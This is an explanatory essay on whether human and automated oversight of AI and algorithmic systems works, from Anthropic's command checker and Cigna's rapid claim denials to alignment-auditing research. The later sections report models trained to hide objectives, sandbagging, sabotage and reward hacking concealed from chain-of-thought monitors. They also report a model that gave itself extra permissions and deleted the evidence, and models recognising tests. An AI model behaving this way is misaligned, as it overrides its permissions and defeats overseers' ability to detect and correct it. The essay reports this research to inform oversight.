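The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

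Anthropic says the checker does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and advises users to review important changes themselves. The advice is sensible, but the experiment suggests that careful review is rare by the fiftieth prompt. The checker also returns control to the user if it blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in a session. By then the user may not have followed the work for hours. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in the most difficult cases.

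Replacing the approver with a checker also does little to expose a flawed objective, because the checker only tests whether a command is safe and fits the user's request. It might stop the timetable system from deleting the passenger records, but it would have no basis for stopping the system from dropping the hospital stop, since the council asked for punctual buses.

People can at least measure how well such a checker works. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions and told Anthropic which had succeeded. Anthropic improved the checker, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The checker now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and its miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. This method depends on agreement about what counts as an attack, so to test a checker of objectives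 in the same way, someone would first have to decide which objectives are wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that approvals can also mislead developers, who may treat them as a sign of success. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on those approvals would produce more such summaries. The researchers have not measured this risk, but it closely resembles what happened when OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs-up ratings.

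### When reviewers trust the machine or fear the boss

People also approve bad recommendations when they are rested and have plenty of time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and ignore evidence against it, or not look for any. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives several examples. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

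Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A short explanation may persuade people to trust a recommendation without giving them what they need to check it.

Some reviewers could see a problem and still have reasons to approve the result. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one without that feature. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

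Managers can also keep reviewers from using their formal authority. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the right to change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, staff were supposed to check the notices, but their performance targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

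Approving without checking can be rational for someone who knows that the agent's interests match hers, but the people who received Robodebt notices had no such assurance about the staff or the algorithm.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review of more than a hundred studies that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved performance when people were better than the AI system at the task, and reduced it when the AI system was better. This suggests that an organisation should work out what its reviewer does better than the AI system before it decides what she should approve. People are clearly worse than Anthropic's checker at spotting dangerous commands, but they may well be better than a timetable system at identifying which journeys a city can't do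 without.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Many American states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer refuses to pay for medical reasons. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, carried out such reviews. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of conditions that justified the treatment. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to deny. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening any patient's file, and one of the doctors said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

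Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000. If she had spent five minutes on each claim, she would have needed about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only an earlier test could have detected. He then went to an outside reviewer, who decided in his favour seven months after the test.

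Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so it could learn very little from the number of appeals about how many denials were wrong. Suppose that 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and that 5% of those patients appealed and won. Cigna would pay 1,500 of the claims, and the other 28,500 patients would have paid the bill themselves or left their doctors unpaid.

Cigna did look at how the system affected its costs. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had always covered, to the list. In a presentation, the company estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test, although it had also acknowledged that patients would be unhappy and might pay more.

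Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. The company described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, without AI or algorithms, for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines, and that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It added that patients have already been treated by then, and that those who used a doctor in Cigna's network shouldn't receive a bill. Cigna said any savings go to its clients, such as employers, and its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

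If these statements are right, the harm was smaller than the number of denials suggests. They don't settle whether doctors really reviewed the claims, because doctors sign only the 6% that PxDx doesn't pay, and Cigna gave no figure in its reply for how long they spend on those. The case is also more worrying in one respect because PxDx is so simple. Anyone at Cigna could have read and understood the list, so the doctors' approval was empty because they lacked time and patients' records, without anyone having to outwit them.

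### What the American court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. It found that the plan's wording rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm and having a doctor merely push the button. The judge added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't even oversee the algorithm.

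At this stage a court has to assume that most of what the plaintiffs allege is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed three patients' claims about PxDx, because Cigna presented evidence that the system had never handled their cases and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

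The case is moving slowly. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which lawyers for both sides signed. The lawyers proposed giving the patients until 29 October to ask the court for permission to represent a wider group. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the patients sued. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

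### How European law tells a real review from a token one

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, when they are based "solely" on automated processing. A company may make such decisions only in certain circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent, and must provide safeguards.

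This gives companies a reason to add a person who signs. Wilson and colleagues point out that someone may have no protection under these rules if a human handled their case, even if that human did nothing useful. A token reviewer can therefore leave people with fewer rights than they would have without one.

Regulators have tried to close this gap. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that they count a review only if it is meaningful, so the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A doctor who never opens the patient's file would fail the second requirement, as would the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims without seeing why the model had selected them.

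In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. Banks use the scores when they decide whether to lend, so SCHUFA could say that it never refused anyone a loan. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The court considered what determined the outcome rather than who had formal authority, so an organisation can't escape Article 22 merely by having a human make the final decision if that human nearly always does what the score suggests.

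Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, and disregard, reverse or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

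Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A company could meet much of it with a good manual and a stop button. Telling people about automation bias is also a weak remedy if experienced specialists are subject to it, as they were in the mammogram experiment.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a more precise test based on how a person's input can change the result. In their example, if a route planner offers a driver one route, she can only accept or reject it. If it offers several, she can choose between them. If it prompts her for input as it works, she can shape the routes it considers. They argue that the law should push developers towards this last arrangement, and that SCHUFA could have used it to avoid breaking Article 22.

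Questions can also cover far more possibilities than a list. Twenty yes-or-no questions distinguish more than a million combinations (2^20), and nobody could compare that many routes. A council choosing between three finished timetables would have a real choice, but all three might leave out the hospital. If the system asked early whether it could drop stops where passengers board slowly, the council could say no. Chiodo and colleagues recognise that a system can also ask many pointless questions or ignore the answers, so counting the questions wouldn't prove that the oversight is real.

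As a simpler precaution, the European Data Protection Supervisor's report suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and protect those affected accordingly. The organisation would then gain nothing by adding a reviewer who only signs off on the recommendations.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

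In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people generally can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies still make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms because the promise of a human check is reassuring.

The second problem is more serious for correcting flawed objectives. Green argues that this useless safeguard creates a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability" for the damage (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). An agency that has promised human review has less reason to ask whether the algorithm should exist, and it can blame the reviewer if something goes wrong.

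Green proposes that institutions do most of the scrutiny before an agency adopts an algorithm, instead of leaving it to individuals who review each decision. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people can provide that oversight. The public would then review these arguments through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

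Anthropic's experiment shows that agencies could gather such evidence. Before a system affects anyone, an agency could plant wrong recommendations in a trial run and count how many its staff reject. If they caught 13.6%, the agency could hardly present them as a safeguard. Green's approach also asks people to decide on the objective once, which fits the finding that users examine plans much more closely than commands. A public reviewer who read that a hospital score predicts cost might have asked why it doesn't predict illness.

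The proposal has weaknesses too. The public can rubber-stamp an AI system as easily as an official can if nobody knows what to look for. A review before adoption also can't find flaws that appear only in use. And it would delay good systems, which matters if the existing human process is worse.

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing" for claims of human involvement that serve mainly to make a system look safe, by analogy with greenwashing. They advise people who hear such a claim to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful that organisations can make oversight work. They suggest planting errors for reviewers to catch, regular breaks, practice without AI and a rule that reviewers must not benefit from approving the output. Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how carefully people review is a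 form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to satisfy whatever the organisation tracks.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise a long series of actions as they happen. The distinction is fair, but much of their evidence that overseeing AI wears down people's skills comes from developers' own accounts and early studies. Anthropic's testers became less careful within a single session, which is little evidence of what happens to their skills over years.

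### What a signature is still good for

A named decision-maker can be useful even if she catches no errors, because the person affected knows whom to challenge and a court has someone to hold responsible. Van Terheyden received a signed letter and could appeal against it. The patients' lawsuit relies on the promise that a medical director would decide. If the plans had openly said that software would match the codes, the patients would have a weaker case.

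Chiodo and colleagues accept part of this defence. It is fairly easy to say what a person contributed when she only approves or rejects a finished result. She has more influence when she and the system exchange questions and answers many times, but it then becomes hard to say whether her choices or the system's output caused the harm. They consider this trade-off unavoidable. Courts may therefore find it hardest to determine what caused a harm under the arrangements that give people the most control.

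But a clear answer about who is responsible can be unfair. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software hadn't been programmed to recognise someone crossing the road outside a marked crossing. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person needs to react. The driver had been looking away, reportedly watching a programme on her phone. She faced criminal and civil liability, but Uber was not held legally accountable, even though investigators had criticised its safety culture.

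Appeals have a different weakness because they correct only one decision at a time. Van Terheyden won payment for his blood test, but an insurer can pay every patient who appeals and still keep the same list. People who never learn of a decision, like the patients whom the American hospital score passed over, can't appeal it.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend naming someone responsible for the safety of the whole system and deciding in advance which failures would make the organisation stop using it. For the bus timetable, this person would be the official who chose punctuality as the target, not the clerk who signs the new timetable every spring. The official could be asked to justify the target and would have the power to change it.

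## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted objective

The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment could read the dangerous command before they approved it, but someone looking for a flawed objective has to infer it from the system's behavior alone. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published a direct test of whether people can do this, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model a secret objective and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

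### A model that plays to its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores answers in place of people. The scores are a proxy for what people want, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in them. Marks and colleagues wanted a model whose general aim was to exploit such errors.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers made the model. They invented 52 biases and wrote documents about a fictitious Oxford study that had supposedly found them in all reward models. The biases ranged from harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on these documents, then trained it to act on 47 of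 the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model's planted objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. Researchers trained it to exploit 47 reward-model biases and left out five others to see whether it had learned a general objective or just 47 habits. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy of the model also exploited biases it had never practised.

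To win, a team had to find that objective. A team that reported only the chocolate would have found one effect of the objective but missed the objective itself, like a council that restores one bus stop but keeps the punctuality target.

### Three places to look

Auditors can search for an objective in a model's behaviour, its training data and its internal activity.

The simplest way to examine the model's behaviour is to ask it questions, but it had learned to give innocent answers. Auditors can get around that by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, or continue a text about an assistant with strange habits. Sheshadri and colleagues report that 1.2% of the user messages and 11.4% of the continued texts from the original model revealed something about its biases. In their own copy of the model, both methods almost always failed.

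An auditor who has the training data can search it by meaning, much as people search the web. A search for "reward model" would find the fictitious Oxford study. But she would have to think of that search herself, and a chocolate omelette gives her no reason to.

Internal activity is harder to read. At each point in a text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks such a list, h, into patterns that it has learned from many texts:

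h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each f gives the strength of that pattern at this point in the text. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many patterns at once, so nearly every f is zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strongest and name it, for example, "criticism of regulation". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that training rewards only reconstructing h accurately. The patterns need not mean anything to a person, and a name may describe something that merely tends to occur alongside the pattern's real role.

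Marks and colleagues gave four teams three days to find an objective planted in a model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams received the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and samples of its training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. Only the three teams with more access found the objective. They used behavioural tests, sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data.

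This result is an encouraging sign that people can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. Even if access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. Later experiments give better evidence.

### The same game with AI auditors

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), an AI investigator that could chat with the model, search the data and read the model's internal activity found the planted objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

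Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would do about as well if someone recognised the right answer among them, since the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43. The investigators may therefore have often made the same mistakes, or the pooling may have lost some correct answers. Anthropic had also developed the investigator on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

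Access to the training data mattered even for tools that read a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recall that AI auditors could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other texts. The autoencoder may have worked largely as a way to search for incriminating documents, but a real model's flaw might come from only a handful of documents, or from none in particular.

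Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a different tool, the *natural language autoencoder*. One copy of the model describes an activation in English, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with this tool but no access to the training data found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, the auditor found it less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of reading activations.

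This is progress, although at least 85% of the audits still failed. Auditors who had the tool didn't find many more odd habits, but they more often connected a habit to its cause, because descriptions of the model's activity behind a chocolate recipe sometimes included the phrase "known reward model biases". The result also depended on which stage of the model's processing they examined. Descriptions of activity from a later stage mentioned individual biases but not the idea that linked them.

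Auditors who received only the early training texts, which included the invented documents, did better than auditors who received all the data. The second group assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and spent most of their time searching there.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing auditors on a single model can't show how they would do on other flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two methods of training the model not to confess. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is faking solutions to impossible programming problems, and a third is praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

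An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, then listed up to ten suspected behaviours. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any of them was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
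| A helper that wrote many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another AI auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internal activity. With one of them, which had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and identified the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this favouritism.

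Audit success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Some models had learned from documents describing the behaviour, as in the original game, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then been explicitly penalised in training for confessing. Audits of these models succeeded only 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The original game may therefore have been unusually easy, because its training data contained a written description of the flaw.

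Investigators who failed often had useful evidence or a useful tool. In two thirds of the attempts where they could have the model continue a text, they never did. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions in a model that faked its solutions, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code. The tool that encouraged honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time on those. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a guess is easier than thinking of the right one.

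AuditBench provides an estimate of how many flaws auditors miss, which documented scandals can't provide. With the best tool, auditors missed 42% of the planted flaws. If they found 29 flaws in ordinary models at the same 58% detection rate, the estimated total would be 29 / 0.58 = 50. This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones.

### False alarms and misleading averages

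Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so an auditor who suspects a flaw is always right. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute also included sound models. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it can, for example to hide a dangerous ability. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had 160 person-hours to work out which ones were sandbagging.

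The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three sound models, some of which had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. Guessing at random would have gotten two or three right on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, the auditors got two right. They could examine the models' internal activity from the start, so such access alone doesn't guarantee success.

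However, Taylor and colleagues found that the flaw was easier to remove than to detect. Training a model on a single correct answer from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagger. It also improved some sound models, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. But developers could train every model this way before a test without knowing which ones needed it. Someone must know a correct answer for the method to work, so it wouldn't help a council that doesn't know what a good timetable looks like.

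False alarms also affect how much comfort a clean audit should give. Let p be the share of models with a hidden flaw, s the share of flawed models that auditors catch and f the share of sound models they wrongly accuse. The chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose one model in ten is flawed and auditors wrongly accuse 20% of sound models. If they catch 58% of flawed models, a clean report lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.5%. If they catch only 22.2%, as in the hardest AuditBench cases, a clean report lowers it to 9.8%. A regulator who approved the model because of the second report would have almost no more evidence that it was sound than before the audit.

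Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two sound models and ran a light version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations, and an experienced researcher, given two hours to judge the results, classified all five models correctly.

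The AI auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations himself. This is a good reason to keep people in audits and to give them more than a summary. The council with its monthly punctuality figure is in much the same position as someone who reads only the averages.

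### Audits of models that people use

Developers have also used these tools on models they planned to release. Anthropic tested one AI auditor on ten planted behaviours, and it found seven. Anthropic also used this auditor to examine Claude 4. The auditor produces many worrying conversations that a person then has to review.

In their audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced a flaw that nobody had planted. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. This was easy to notice, but the cause was unclear. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of the other language. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. They could confirm the explanation because they had the data.

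Other audits have found behaviour closer to the planted objective. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions that researchers found cases during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the task nor the model's answer mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. The tool described the deletion as an attempt to avoid detection.

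Audits become less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. Using the same tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Access to real material can make tests more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor real instructions, tools and code from everyday use. The auditor's score rose from 4.6% to 32.8% on their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones. The tested models cheated about as often as before, so in this case the less realistic tests hadn't hidden much cheating.

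### Flaws that nobody planted

The auditors in these games knew that there was, or might be, a flaw to find, a warning that a city council does not have. The flaws were also planted through a short period of extra training, and such flaws can leave clearer traces than objectives that develop gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limit of AuditBench.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses, such as a coding error, then changed the prompts and measured how often each response still occurred. AI predictors that hadn't seen these results judged whether a particular change would alter the response. Some predictors only read the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that answers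 questions about activations. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, but none improved the predictions here.

The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. This weakens the case for relying on them to trace a flaw. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, and that the tools may do better on more complex ones such as deliberate deception, which could leave a more distinct pattern. They still recommend treating the tools' causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them.

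Šekrst and Geld are similarly cautious about natural language autoencoders, because a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a nickname can identify a person without describing him. They worry that a regulator who hears that the tool reveals a model's "true thoughts" will treat its descriptions as testimony, or the absence of incriminating ones as proof of innocence. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

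The tools are improving quickly. In November 2026 Bazzani and Mossing improved natural language autoencoders on most of their tests by using activations from more of the model and rewarding true statements during a short final stage of training. But the improved version was no better at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Longer training also improved the tool's reconstructions while making it worse at some auditing tasks, so the score used to train it is an imperfect proxy for its usefulness in audits.

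### Who gets to look inside

Most of the successful searches for the original objective used the model's weights, its training data or both, which outsiders seldom have. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) notes that external auditors of unreleased models can generally only send messages and read the replies. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* adds that independent auditors rarely see training data, code or records of how a model was trained. These auditors are roughly in the position of the fourth team, and customers usually are too. A council that licenses a timetable system, for example, can't demand the weights of the language model inside it.

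Auditors can partly get around this. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) points out that anyone can download and inspect an open-weight model, although its developer may still keep the training data private. AuditBench's best tools need no access to activations, and some work wherever an auditor can control how the model's text begins. Anthropic also offers Petri to everyone, and its *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 test scenarios, as well as measures to keep models from recognising a test.

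Governments could also require developers to grant access. The Dutch data protection regulator learned how the tax authority selected parents only when its inspectors demanded the model's scorecards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), a proposal with 48 authors, calls for outside auditors to have deep but secure access to confidential information. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit with a time limit to continuous checks that can withstand deception, and recommends the lowest as a baseline for advanced AI in general. The British auditors also had a time limit, and they did worse than chance on models built to deceive them.

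Legal access would help most with objectives that developers didn't intend. If an auditor who could see every weight and document reported that the timetable system maximises punctuality, the council would reply that it had ordered exactly that, and someone would still have to ask the patients whether that objective serves them.

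## What AI laboratories fix and what they miss in their own models

AI laboratories can inspect their own models without anyone's permission. They hold the weights and training data, employ many of the people who know how to interpret them, and can retrain or withdraw a model whenever they like. If having the right to correct a system is ever enough to correct it, it should be enough for these laboratories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of attempts to repair their models, including some that went wrong.

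### A penalty on the model's written reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of another AI system, because it can reveal *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that doesn't give the user what they wanted. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that passes the tests without fixing the program.

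Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of hacking-related words in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

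Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training, 112 of them silently, and that 26% more signs of hacking means 26% more shortcuts. Late in training it would take 1,260, 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the shortcuts it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. An engineer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

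Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty did not take the model's reasoning into account. In that run the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it in the original run. The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, since a model can learn more of them by practising on tasks where they earn reward.

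Penalizing the sign of a flaw can leave the flaw itself in place. In a hypothetical example, honest work on a hard programming task succeeds half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while a shortcut always earns 1. A developer could subtract 0.8 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut, or could use a checker that examines the finished code, finds 60% of the shortcuts and subtracts 1 for each one it finds.

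| Behaviour | No penalty | Penalty on the words | Penalty on the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

With a penalty on the words, the silent shortcut earns the most, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that because it never applies to silence. A penalty on the shortcut itself makes honest work the best choice. If the checker finds a share d of all shortcuts and the penalty is λ, honest work earns more whenever

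1 − dλ < 0.5

This assumes the checker is equally likely to find every shortcut. If it always finds some kinds and never finds others, training will favour the kinds it misses, much as in Christiano's selection argument.

OpenAI had found the same effect earlier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning as it worked on programming tasks. This caught far more hacking than monitoring the second model's actions alone. When the researchers also rewarded that model for innocent-looking reasoning, it eventually hacked at a significant rate without revealing this in its reasoning. They advised developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning, even if that means tolerating some visible misbehaviour. A year and a half later, Google's report showed how easily such pressure can arise unintentionally.

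Google could measure the damage because it had the solutions as well as the reasoning, and a similar run to compare them with. Institutions often have only the equivalent of the reasoning. If the bus council fined its software firm for every dropped stop mentioned in the firm's annual report, the next report would probably mention none. The council couldn't rerun the year without the fine to see what the fine had changed.

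### When models stop writing things down

Models' written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to how they reach their answers, even where nobody penalises it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Part of the reason may be that more capable models need to write down less of their reasoning.

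Cheng describes a related ability, a model's control over what appears in its written reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Google had full authority over the model and full access to it, but no benchmark for this ability existed when it released the model. The ability isn't a flaw in itself, and having it doesn't mean that a model has concealed anything. But it made reading the model's reasoning, a common safety check, less trustworthy without affecting any of the measures people were using.

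OpenAI added a similar warning about clean results to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, six days after publishing it: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

In response, according to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from working mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks function to spending more time finding misbehaviour that models don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Auditors who used interpretability tools in the planted-objective experiments still missed many of the objectives, so the tools can't yet replace written reasoning.

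### AI researchers and ten known failures

Laboratories increasingly use AI to correct flaws in their models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this approach on ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure. These included deception, flattery, invented facts, and compliance with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each failure, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

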